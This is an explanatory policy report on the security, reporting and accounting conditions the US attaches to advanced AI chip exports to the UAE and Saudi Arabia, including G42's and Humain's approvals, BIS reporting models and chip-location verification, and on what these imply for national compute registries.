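# US conditions on AI chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and what they mean for national compute registries

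## How the United States approved AI chips for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running artificial intelligence models that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). The American company Nvidia designs most of those discussed here: the A100, H100 and H200, and the newer, much more powerful GB300 from its Blackwell generation. Since 2024 the US government has let companies send advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, whose governments want to host very large AI data centers. It has attached conditions on security, who may use the chips, and reporting. Conditions like these, which an exporting state requires others to meet in order to receive chips, are called exporter-side conditions.

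A national compute registry is a record of the advanced AI chips in a country, kept by that country (the host state) under its own law. The law lets the state require declarations from whoever holds the chips and check those declarations. If a Gulf company already has to tell the United States how many chips it has and where they are, a registry might look redundant, or it might be easy to build from the same records. Which is closer to the truth depends on what the US conditions contain and who sees the results, and much of that is not public.

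### Licenses, exemptions and promises

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export controls. A license is its permission for a particular export. The exporter's application describes the goods, the buyer and the end user (the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item). BIS can refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. The conditions are part of the license, so a company that breaks one violates US export law.

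In practice, whether an exporter needs a license depends largely on the destination. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a Federal Register notice, explains that the license requirement for the most powerful chips is worldwide, but that BIS enforced it selectively under guidance from May 2025 and May 2026. BIS enforced it only for certain groups of countries, and for companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Until July 2026, the UAE was in one of those groups, a list of countries that raise missile-technology concerns. Saudi Arabia is on the same list.

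An exemption lets exporters ship without applying for a license. Some exemptions are license exceptions, which anyone who meets published conditions can use. Others drop the license requirement for named recipients. According to *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 rule dropped the requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to G42 and some other UAE buyers. With a license, officials review a deal beforehand and can write terms to fit it, whereas under an exemption, every shipment that fits the rule is approved in advance.

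Companies also make promises that are easy to mistake for license terms. When G42 (2025) welcomed its export approval, its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company would keep matching in the United States what it builds in the UAE. A license may or may not require this. If none does, G42 could stop without breaking export law.

A contract between companies binds them more firmly than a public statement, but BIS can punish a breach only if it has written the same duties into a license or a rule. Microsoft describes a binding agreement with G42 under which both companies are to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, physical security, export controls and "Know Your Customer" checks on who is renting or using computing power. Although it is called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, its parties are the two private companies. The two governments advised on the text, and Microsoft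 also consulted Republicans and Democrats in Congress.

In May 2025 the UAE government gave an assurance that it would bring its national security regulations closer to those of the United States. Such an assurance binds one state to another, and it affects companies only when the host government passes a law or issues an instruction. It is the instrument closest to a national registry, because a registry also has to rest on the host state's law.

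### The companies and the campus

G42 (Group 42 Holding Ltd) is an Abu Dhabi artificial intelligence, cloud computing and data center company. Microsoft calls it the UAE's "sovereign AI company". G42's subsidiary Core42 runs the AI infrastructure and cloud business, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Its investors include Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's $385 billion wealth fund; the American private equity firm Silver Lake; and Microsoft, according to The Next Web, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft says it invested $1.5 billion. G42's ownership may soon change, because the July 2026 rule gives G42 and Core42 until April 2027 to become US companies, and Bloomberg has reported talks about American ownership.

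Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs the UAE's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. An Emirati registry would therefore have to demand declarations from a company whose chairman holds two of the government posts most concerned with AI.

*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) describes MGX as a state-backed Emirati investment firm. BIS has said it intends to look favorably on license applications involving MGX for semiconductors and servers. MGX's position is weaker than G42's because exporters still have to apply.

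Humain, the Saudi counterpart of G42, is a subsidiary of the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. Nvidia announced a partnership with Humain and described a plan for up to 500 megawatts of data centers and several hundred thousand GPUs over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s.

The largest project in either country is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The 10-square-mile site is planned to have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, with nuclear, solar and gas power. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), G42 is to build the campus, American companies are to help operate it, and the computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centers. The campus includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42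 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. The UAE's ambassador in Washington expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, according to *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025).

### Microsoft's licenses and the May 2025 framework

Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain licenses for the UAE under the Biden administration. It used them to accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. Microsoft credits its work to meet "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions", which it does not list. Because Microsoft is both the exporter and the operator of the data centers, BIS can pursue the company responsible for the chips in the United States, which makes enforcement simpler than it would be against a foreign buyer.

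The terms of the chip trade became a matter between governments in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two states announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) gives the most specific account of the UAE's commitments. The UAE committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". It also agreed to further align its national security regulations with American ones, including protections against diversion, the movement of chips to a place, holder or use that the United States has not authorized. The White House linked these commitments to an earlier Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. According to the Commerce Department's announcement, the two governments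 would also work together on stronger customer checks for the campus.

US commitments are clearer in the Emirati account of the deal, the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). In it, the United States agrees to facilitate deeper technology cooperation, including the launch of the first 1-gigawatt data center. The two governments also agree to make it easier for UAE investment funds to invest in the United States, and to set up a working group within 30 days to implement the framework and to monitor and assess progress.

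The American and Emirati accounts differ slightly. The ministry refers to an Emirati program of investment in American digital infrastructure, but does not mention matching data centers. It also leaves out the alignment of security regulations, and refers instead to "joint commitments" and a data center that meets "robust US security standards". Both texts are summaries for the public, so the difference may be one of emphasis. But only the American account says that the UAE would change its own regulations, which is the commitment most relevant to a registry. Neither text mentions the UAE keeping its own record of chips.

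In September 2025 Microsoft obtained further licenses, the first that the Trump administration had granted to any company for GPUs in the UAE. They allow another 60,400 A100-equivalents, this time as GB300s, under what Microsoft calls "updated and stringent technology safeguards". This brings Microsoft's total for the two rounds to 81,900 A100-equivalents, a measure of computing power. A GB300 does the work of many A100s, so the 60,400 figure represents far fewer physical chips, and an inspector counting chips in the data centers would not arrive at Microsoft's total.

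### The Saudi partnership and the November 2025 approvals

Saudi Arabia's agreement came six months after the UAE's, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's visit to Washington. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and the Saudi foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership on November 19, 2025, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’*. The State Department described the partnership as covering the supply of advanced semiconductors, AI applications and infrastructure, "building national capabilities" and high-value investments (MLex, *US signs strategic partnership on AI with Saudi Arabia*, 2025). The Saudi communications ministry gave a similar list that also included joint research and knowledge transfer (Gad, *Saudi Arabia, US forge AI strategic partnership*, 2025).

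The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) describes an AI Memorandum of Understanding that gives the kingdom access to American systems "while protecting U.S. technology from foreign influence". This is probably the agreement discussed above under a different name, or a companion to it. The American commitment to provide access to chips and systems is reasonably clear, but the Saudi commitment is less so. The crown prince raised his country's investment pledge in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion, but that covers infrastructure, technology and industry in general, with no formula tying American data centers to Saudi ones. The fact sheet does not specify which government must protect the technology, and it contains no Saudi commitment to change regulations like the one the White House attributed to the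 UAE.

On the day of the signing, the Commerce Department approved exports to G42 and Humain, allowing each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* covers the conditions in two sentences. The approvals depend on both companies "meeting rigorous security and reporting requirements", and BIS "is engaging with the companies" about these requirements and will keep checking whether both comply. The present tense of "is engaging" suggests that officials and the companies were still working out at least some of the details when the approvals were announced.

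Commerce did not publish the requirements. G42 said that its own system of controls, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and was approved under Commerce and BIS guidelines. Commerce's statement does not mention this system. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) repeated the official phrase about requirements in place of the actual terms, as most later accounts have done.

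In a January 2026 memo, Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, called for the conditions to be published. He argued that this would turn a "vague mandate" into a clear roadmap, so that chipmakers and data center operators could invest with confidence. Every trusted partner would also work to the same standard on site security, cybersecurity and leakage to restricted countries. He also wanted a defined period between approval and delivery, because chips lose value quickly as newer ones appear. Soliman favors the exports, and his reasons for publication are commercial. Publication would also clarify what G42 must report. Outsiders cannot tell from the official phrase alone whether it must provide a count of its chips, a list of its customers, or only reports of security breaches. Of these, only a regular count would resemble what a registry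 collects.

The approved quantities were small compared with the planned data centers. Soliman estimates that a 1-gigawatt data center needs roughly 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would be enough for about 70 megawatts. At that ratio, G42's approved chips would fill about a third of the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, and the rest would have to come under other licenses or, since July 2026, without a license. Soliman thought the decision mattered because it set up a legal and regulatory mechanism for much larger exports later. If he was right, the unpublished terms may have served as a template for those exports, and their content matters more than the first 35,000 chips would suggest.

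### What Humain has been licensed to receive since

A few hours before the November 2025 approval, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). The approval covered about 6% of that number.

TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that systems using the MI355X, an advanced AI chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, were running in Saudi Arabia and serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". The companies did not say in their announcement which license covered these systems. Commerce defined the 2025 ceiling as the "equivalent" of a number of GB300s, so AMD chips could count toward it. BIS could also have granted a separate license without announcing it.

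In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a further program of around 27,000 GPUs and up to 84 megawatts, to begin in the last quarter of the year, with large deployments from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is due to get 50 of those megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If each GPU counts as one, 27,000 fits under the ceiling of 35,000. It may not fit if the AMD systems or earlier Nvidia deliveries have used part of the allowance, or if the new GPUs are more powerful than the GB300 and each counts as more than one.

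The only quantity of chips that Humain can be shown to have permission to buy is still the original 35,000 GB300-equivalents. A purchase plan is not a license, and Hancock's November 2026 survey of the Gulf's chip deals mentions no Humain approval after the one in 2025. The July 2026 exemption does not cover Humain because it applies only to the UAE. A November 2026 rule restored license requirements for the groups of countries that include Saudi Arabia, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The 35,000 figure is a limit on purchases, and Commerce's statement does not give the number delivered.

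## Reporting conditions: counting the chips and checking the count

The reporting requirements on G42 and Humain are unpublished. The closest published models are two sets of rules that BIS wrote for foreign data centers, in October 2024 and January 2025. They show what BIS wanted to know about exported chips and how it planned to check the information it received.

An accounting condition is an exporter-side condition that requires records or reports about the chips or who is using them. It can require up to five facts. Quantity is the number of chips of each model, or their total computing power. Identity is which individual chips they are, usually by serial number. Location can be as broad as a country or as narrow as a rack. The holder is the company that physically has the chips, which may not be their owner. Use is whose work the chips are running and what kind of work it is.

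The same license may include other conditions that produce none of these facts. A security condition, such as a rule about guards or passwords, makes theft harder, but a company can obey it without giving anyone a count. An investment condition, such as the Emirati promise of matching data centers, or an ownership condition, such as G42's April 2027 deadline, would not reveal a missing rack either.

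### The 2024 program for pre-approved data centers

A validated end user is a company that BIS has examined in advance, so that exporters can send it listed goods without a separate license for each sale. The program originally covered companies in China and India. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centers in other countries where advanced AI chips need a license, except countries under a US arms embargo. Each approval applies to particular sites. BIS expected the expansion to bring only about ten applications.

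An approved data center company must report to BIS's Office of Exporter Services in Washington twice a year. The report due on July 15 covers January to June, and the one due on January 15 covers July to December of the previous year. Each report contains the current inventory of items received under the program, the dates they arrived and who received them, a description of how the computing power is used, and a list of current customers with a description of what each one uses it for. The regulation qualifies these requirements with "as appropriate", and BIS sets the details in each company's approval, so two approved companies might not report the same things.

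BIS can compare these reports with the supplier's records. A company that ships the chips from one foreign country to another (a reexporter) must file its own report every six months, giving the recipient, destination, quantity, value and export classification. Every shipper must also send the data center a written list of each shipment's contents, and both must keep a copy. If a reexporter reports sending 5,000 chips and the data center reports receiving 4,900, BIS has a reason to ask about the other 100.

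The program also allows the holder to move chips within a country only to another of its own approved sites, and requires separate permission to send them abroad. These restrictions make the reports easier to check, because a chip can lawfully be in only a few places.

The report has two weaknesses as a count. It covers items received under the program, so it could miss chips that the same company obtained in another way. It also requires a current inventory but not an explanation of what has left since the last one. The 2024 rule also lets the conditions lapse if the chips stop needing a license for that destination, although BIS may still review the records of earlier shipments.

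### The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was the Biden administration's attempt to manage the spread of AI chips worldwide. It required a license for every destination, with exceptions for trusted countries and companies. It also rewrote the conditions for validated data centers, which appear in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*.

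Some of these conditions limited where a company could put its computing power. A company based in a listed allied country, for example, could place no more than 7% of its total in any single country outside the allied group. Computing power was counted in total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power, which can be added up across chips. To check this limit, BIS has to know both the company's worldwide total and how much it has in the country in question.

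The reporting duty was therefore much broader than in the 2024 program. Each February 1 and August 1, the company had to give BIS "and other agencies" a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" for itself, its parent companies and its subsidiaries. The accounting covered the quantities and types of chips bought, approved for export, transferred, installed, and transferred but not yet installed. It also covered attrition, meaning chips no longer in service because of loss, damage, failure, relocation or resale.

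Read literally, one clause limits the site-by-site count of installed chips to the United States and a group of close allies that includes neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the paragraph containing the clause begins by requiring a complete account, and the next clause covers computing power everywhere except Macau and countries under an arms embargo.

Several other duties in Supplement No. 10 would have supported the count. The company had to inspect and inventory each shipment on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days. The supplement lists these duties under transit security, but the arrival inventory is really an accounting condition. The company also had to dispose of old chips in a verifiable way, keep its records for five years, and cooperate with BIS audits of its records and facilities.

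| | 2024 program | January 2025 rule (never enforced) |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Current inventory of items received under the program | All chips by type, total computing power, and losses by cause |
| Identity | Serial numbers not specified | Serial numbers not specified |
| Location | Approved sites only; no breakdown by site specified | Breakdown by facility |
| Holder | Who received the items | The company, its parents and subsidiaries, and anyone it transferred chips to |
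| Use | Description of use and list of customers | Usage logs kept by the company; no customer list in the chip report |
| Frequency | Every six months | Every six months |
| Recipient | BIS | BIS and other US agencies |

The government of the country where the chips are doesn't receive a copy under either model, but it has a role in admission. Under the 2024 program, US officials consider whether it has given assurances about safe and secure use, and a company seeking approval needs its government to approach the Commerce and State Departments. The 2025 version required an arrangement between the two governments for any company with "national" status. According to JD Supra, a legal publishing service, this status was for companies based outside the allied group and let them receive chips in one specified country.

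### What is left after the November 2026 rescission

Companies were due to start complying with most of the Diffusion Rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, Commerce announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. The announcement did not remove the rule's text from the regulations, and Supplement No. 10 was still there in August 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office to decide whether the press release counted as a rule.

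BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) ended this uncertainty in November 2026 by formally rescinding the regulations that implemented the Diffusion Rule, which BIS says it never enforced. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), treats the rescission as formalizing the decision of May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the regulations: a license exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of a rule covering chips made abroad with American technology. Neither contains a reporting duty for data centers.

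The January 2025 chip accounting is very probably no longer in force, since it came from the rescinded rule and Morrison Foerster does not list it among the parts that were kept. The 2024 program probably survives, because BIS created it in a separate, earlier rule, and undoing the 2025 changes would most naturally return it to its original form. If so, only the weaker of the two counts is still in force, and it applies only to companies that BIS has approved under the program.

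The November rule also contains a newer kind of reporting condition. The rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts sales to companies headquartered in the United States if whoever exports or transfers the chips files certain reports. This condition does not apply to the Gulf, but it shows that BIS can drop a license requirement and still ask for information.

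### What can be inferred about G42 and Humain

BIS approved G42 and Humain individually, so neither published model necessarily applies to them. It is reasonable to infer that both companies file periodic reports on their chips, perhaps every six months, because BIS wrote both models and each calls for a report at that interval, starting with an inventory. There is less reason to infer that the companies also list their customers, because only the 2024 program includes a customer list in the regular report.

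The Trump administration had rejected the Diffusion Rule before it approved these sales, so it may not have copied the rule's reporting terms. The 35,000 ceiling also doesn't prove that BIS receives a count from the Gulf, because BIS could enforce a purchase limit using only the sellers' shipping records. Those records would show how many chips had been shipped to Abu Dhabi or Riyadh, but not how many were still there a year later.

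### A worked ledger

The figures below show how a shipping record differs from a running count. They describe an imaginary site with 35,000 chips, in racks of 72, over the first half of a year.

| Entry (invented figures) | Chips |
|---|---|
| Opening stock, January 1 | 30,000 |
| New deliveries | +6,000 |
| Returned from repair | +150 |
| Sent away for repair | −250 |
| Moved to the company's second site (12 racks) | −864 |
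| Failed and destroyed | −36 |
| **Expected stock, June 30** | **35,000** |
| Physical count, June 30 | 34,880 |
| **Gap** | **120** |

In the ledger, the expected stock is the opening stock plus receipts minus removals. Here the inspectors find 120 fewer chips than expected. They then learn that one more rack left for the second site on June 29, but a clerk didn't record the move until July 2. This accounts for 72 chips and lowers the expected stock to 34,928. They also find 40 failed chips in a storeroom, which they had missed because they counted only the racks. This raises the count to 34,920, which leaves eight chips missing.

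A discrepancy of eight chips in 35,000 could be a typing error or a theft, and the totals alone don't show which. With serial numbers, the company could identify the eight chips and find out when each was last connected to the network and who last handled it. Serial numbers also protect against someone replacing a working chip with a dead one, which a simple count would miss.

Failed chips are a particular problem because chips often fail, which makes failure a convenient excuse for missing ones. A failed chip should stay in the ledger until there is proof of its destruction, such as a certificate listing its serial number. Otherwise, a company could record working chips as broken and then sell them. The January 2025 rule would have required companies to report failures and dispose of chips verifiably. Under the 2024 program, if a company had 30,000 chips, added 6,000 and now held 35,000,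 it would report the 35,000. BIS could work out that the total should be 36,000, but the company would not have to explain the missing 1,000 in its regular report.

Chips sent for repair have left the site but still belong to the company. In the example, 250 went out and 150 came back, so 100 should be at the repairer's. The ledger needs a separate line for them until they return. Manufacturers often send a replacement instead of the original. The quantity is then correct, but the serial number is new, and the company still has to account for the old chip. Under the 2024 program, sending a chip to a repair shop abroad would require separate permission.

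Moving racks changes each site's figures but not the company's total. The 864 chips should appear as a removal at the first site and a receipt at the second. If the two sites use different dates, chips on a truck at the end of June can appear in both ledgers or in neither. A single national total would avoid this problem, but it would hide any move to a site that BIS had not approved.

Chips would be hardest to account for after an attack. Suppose a missile destroys a hall containing 2,000 chips. The company can write them off, but the remains may be impossible to count after a fire, and someone could have removed a few hundred chips beforehand or during the cleanup. The best evidence would be a list of serial numbers made before the attack and stored elsewhere, along with network records showing when each chip was last running. The ledger should list chips that inspectors have confirmed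 destroyed separately from those presumed destroyed. The January 2025 rule had categories for loss and damage but did not specify what evidence a company would need.

### Who checks the count

Both models rely first on the company's own reports. In the 2024 program, applicants must agree to on-site reviews by US officials, and BIS can ask to see the records behind their reports, including those on inventory, deliveries, use and customers. These reviews are mainly of records, but officials may also verify that the company is meeting its conditions, which could reasonably include counting chips. The January 2025 rule was more explicit, giving BIS access to "records and facilities".

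That rule also required an accredited outside assessor to certify each year that the data centers met US government security standards. These standards require an inventory of system components, so an assessor would have checked that the company kept one. But the certificate concerned security controls, and BIS could not have used it to confirm that 35,000 chips were present.

BIS's own visits are called end-use checks. Officials visit the buyer before or after an export to confirm that the goods are, or will be, at the location given in the paperwork and used as described. Export control officers posted abroad do many of these checks. In 2024 BIS had about a dozen such officers worldwide, one of them in Dubai. It made more than 1,000 checks in each of the fiscal years 2022 and 2023, covering every kind of controlled product, from aircraft parts to machine tools. Its total budget was about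 $191 million in fiscal 2024. These figures predate the large Gulf approvals, but they show roughly the scale at which BIS was working when it designed the two models.

An inspector can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose that 350 of the 35,000 chips on the company's list (1%) are missing from the imaginary site. If the inspector asks to see 300 chips chosen at random by serial number, there is about a 95% chance that at least one will be missing. A small team could do that in a short visit. If only eight chips were missing, the team would have to examine about 10,900, nearly a third of the site, to have the same chance of finding a loss. Sampling is therefore a realistic way to detect large-scale diversion, but it works poorly for small thefts. It also depends on a full list of serial numbers, which neither published model clearly requires.

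Software can read serial numbers much faster than a person opening servers, and without interrupting customers' work. But the inspector then has to trust that the company's computers report the true numbers, so it would still be sensible to check some of the chips in person.

US officials can search a building in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh only if the company agrees and the host government tolerates it. If either refuses, BIS can stop the supply of chips. The penalties in Supplement No. 10 included loss of validated status and denial of future licenses. The threat is serious while a company is waiting for hundreds of thousands of chips, but much weaker once it has all it wants.

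### Who may see the results

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law under which BIS controls these exports, makes most of this information confidential. BIS must withhold license applications, the licenses themselves, and information that companies submit under reporting requirements from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that release is in the national interest. Congressional committees responsible for export controls can request the information. This confidentiality helps explain why the G42 and Humain terms are unpublished. The 2024 program is a little more open, because BIS says it will list each approved data center by name and location in the regulations.

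The confidentiality provision covers public disclosure and does not flatly ban sharing data with another government. But it gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia no right to see what BIS receives. BIS would have to agree to share it, probably under an arrangement that protected the companies' commercial secrets. BIS might hesitate to share a customer list in particular, since it could reveal the business of American cloud companies and their clients to a foreign state that owns some of their competitors.

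The host state can get the count more directly from the company, because the law restricts what the US government may disclose, not what a company may do with its own records. G42 could give an Emirati authority the same inventory it gives BIS, unless a license term or a contract forbids it. The UAE could also require G42 by law to do so, and would then not need American permission to obtain the count.

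## Security conditions and G42's Regulated Technology Environment

A security condition is an exporter-side condition meant to stop people from stealing or misusing the chips, customers' data and AI models in a data center. A thief can copy a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) without moving any hardware. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on America's AI Action Plan* (Al Otaiba, 2025) describes the US-UAE standard as one for securing "AI models, chips, data and access".

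A company can meet such a condition without telling anyone how many chips it has. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, also warns that the wrong people can use the chips over a network while every chip stays in its rack. Neither physical security nor a chip count would reveal that kind of misuse.

### G42's controls, one by one

The Regulated Technology Environment (RTE) is G42's system of physical, digital and personnel controls for data centers that hold US chips. G42 says it developed the RTE under the guidance of the US and UAE governments. It also says the controls follow the principles of NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalog of security measures for federal computer systems. G42's public description names only broad categories, such as access controls and personnel screening.

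Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes individual measures without using the name RTE. The measures fit G42's categories, and a G42 spokesperson said the company's security frameworks were "built specifically to meet and exceed license conditions".

G42 keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the building's other systems, including security cameras and cooling. Otherwise an attacker might break into a poorly protected camera and reach the servers from there. An inspector could confirm the separation by reading network plans and tracing cables, but this control produces no running record, and the finding would hold only until someone changed the wiring.

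The choice of equipment leaves more evidence. Semafor reports that G42 built its UAE data centers entirely with Western hardware to avoid a Chinese "backdoor". A G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped $1.7–$2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, some of it from Huawei, although a sizable portion had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen Huawei equipment being removed. An outsider could check G42's purchase records and equipment lists against the machines in the building. A list detailed enough for that check would contain much of the information needed for a chip inventory.

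The computing area uses encryption that meets FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic products. Laboratories test products against the standard and NIST publishes the certificates, so outsiders can look up whether a product passed. A certificate doesn't prove that G42 has switched the encryption on or keeps the keys safe. Encryption protects models and data, but a thief could still use the chips.

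Encryption can also make outside checks harder. G42 executives told the CSIS researchers that software from Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, encrypts data so that foreign governments could obtain it under their own laws but not read it. They had in mind laws such as the American CLOUD Act, which can require technology companies to hand over customer data stored abroad. US officials investigating how a customer had used G42's chips might also be unable to read the customer's data.

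G42 screens workers, visitors and customers, and does not let Chinese nationals work in the data centers. If G42 keeps its screening files and entry records, an auditor could check that everyone who entered in a given month had clearance and was not a Chinese national. The ban applies only to people inside the building, so it does not stop an employee of another nationality from working for China, or a Chinese company from renting the chips remotely, which separate US rules cover.

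Logging probably produces the most evidence. Logs can record who entered a room or signed in to a machine, and when. They are weaker evidence for an outsider because G42 both creates and stores them, so an employee with enough access might be able to delete an entry. G42 could reduce this risk by immediately sending each entry to an outside party, but it does not mention doing so in its description of the RTE.

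G42 also monitors computing levels for signs that a customer is building a model large enough to raise national security concerns. Training a large model typically keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks, while demand for a finished model tends to rise and fall over the day. These measurements record how chips are used, but they could also help check how many there are. Soliman's estimate of 500,000 chips per gigawatt implies about 2 kilowatts per chip, so a hall of 35,000 chips should draw about 70 megawatts during a very large training run. If it drew only 35, an inspector would have reason to ask whether all the chips were there. An outsider would need the raw measurements to make this check, and would also need to know what sets off an alarm and whether G42 must report it.

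### Outside checks on the RTE

In May 2025 Al Otaiba said the RTE would involve regular audits, third-party validations and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He did not name the auditors or say whether they would count chips. If Emirati officials take part in this oversight, they may already have access to some of the records a registry would need, or they may see only an auditor's summary.

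The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data center in late 2024 that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. The UAE government paid the travel costs of some members of the delegation but did not fund the report. The researchers found the site's security plausible and consistent with normal commercial practice, but they could not fully verify G42's broader claims. They also questioned whether commercial security would be enough against a state such as China. They visited before G42's approval in November 2025, and G42 may have tightened its controls since the visit.

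G42 also showed the researchers documents that listed its controls. These included US export license requirements: restrictions on blacklisted companies, "conformity inspections", notice to BIS of any noncompliance, record retention and computer security monitoring. This is a rare public account of actual license terms, although it too predates the 2025 approval. The researchers' list is partial and does not mention a regular chip count, though a conformity inspection could include one. G42 had also voluntarily adopted more than 100 controls from the NIST catalog. The catalog includes an inventory of system components, but the researchers do not say whether G42 chose that control.

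A G42 executive complained that the cost of compliance was driving customers to less strict competitors. G42 therefore has a commercial reason to drop any control it is no longer required to keep. It is unclear how many controls are still mandatory now that G42 can receive chips without a license.

### The Assurance Compute Framework and the common operating picture

In February 2026 G42 announced a plan to track its American chips continuously (The Circuit, *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, 2026). The plan, called the Assurance Compute Framework, is meant to verify where the chips are, who physically controls them and whether their use is authorized. G42 calls the overview this would produce a "common operating picture", a military term for a single display that several commands share. If it covered every chip, it would also show how many there are, which would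 make it much closer to an accounting of the chips than the RTE's security controls are.

The February announcement expressed an "intent to develop and implement" the framework. G42 also "intends" to add cryptographic tracking of how customers use the computing power, but gave no date for either.

The US State Department also distinguished between what was running and what was planned. In a statement after a US-UAE working group met on March 26, it called the RTE "already operational" but described G42 and "its U.S. partners" as "exploring" a common operating picture. It also reaffirmed the UAE's access to American chips "with demonstrable security compliance". Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) quoted the statement in April.

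By July the official Emirati description had changed to the present tense. Almheiri (2026), the UAE's commercial attaché in the United States, wrote in *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* that the common operating picture "gives US partners continuous, verifiable visibility" over American chips in the UAE. G42 may have built the system in the intervening three months. But the article is promotional and does not mention a launch, so the attaché may still have been describing a plan.

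It is also unclear who would see the display. "US partners" could mean the American companies that work with G42, which seems to be how the State Department used the phrase, or it could also include US officials. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, said the approach could give American policymakers confidence in the security of the UAE clusters, according to The Circuit, but that confidence could come from a live display or from occasional reports. G42 promises "structured engagement channels with relevant regulatory authorities", which sounds more like answering officials' questions than giving them access to the display. G42 does not say whether these authorities include Emirati ones.

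G42 has also used the term "common operating picture" more loosely. In November 2025, three months before it announced the tracking plan, G42 welcomed its export approval and said the licensing built on a common operating picture "developed through close U.S.–UAE collaboration". Officials who praise the common operating picture may therefore mean an understanding between governments rather than a system that tracks chips.

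### Checking a chip's location from a distance

G42's announcement does not explain how it would verify chip locations. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), who had compared the options with two colleagues. They judged whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification passed. The others, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, were not secure enough.

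In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply takes one millisecond in total, the chip can be no more than 100 kilometers away. A smuggler can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. A chip moved from Abu Dhabi to Shenzhen, about 6,000 kilometers away, would need at least 60 milliseconds to answer a server in Abu Dhabi. The chip also has to sign its reply with a secret key. Otherwise, another computer near the server could answer for it.

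CSET estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to detect that a chip has gone to China, but it may not be enough to distinguish the UAE–US AI Campus from another data center in Abu Dhabi. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it.

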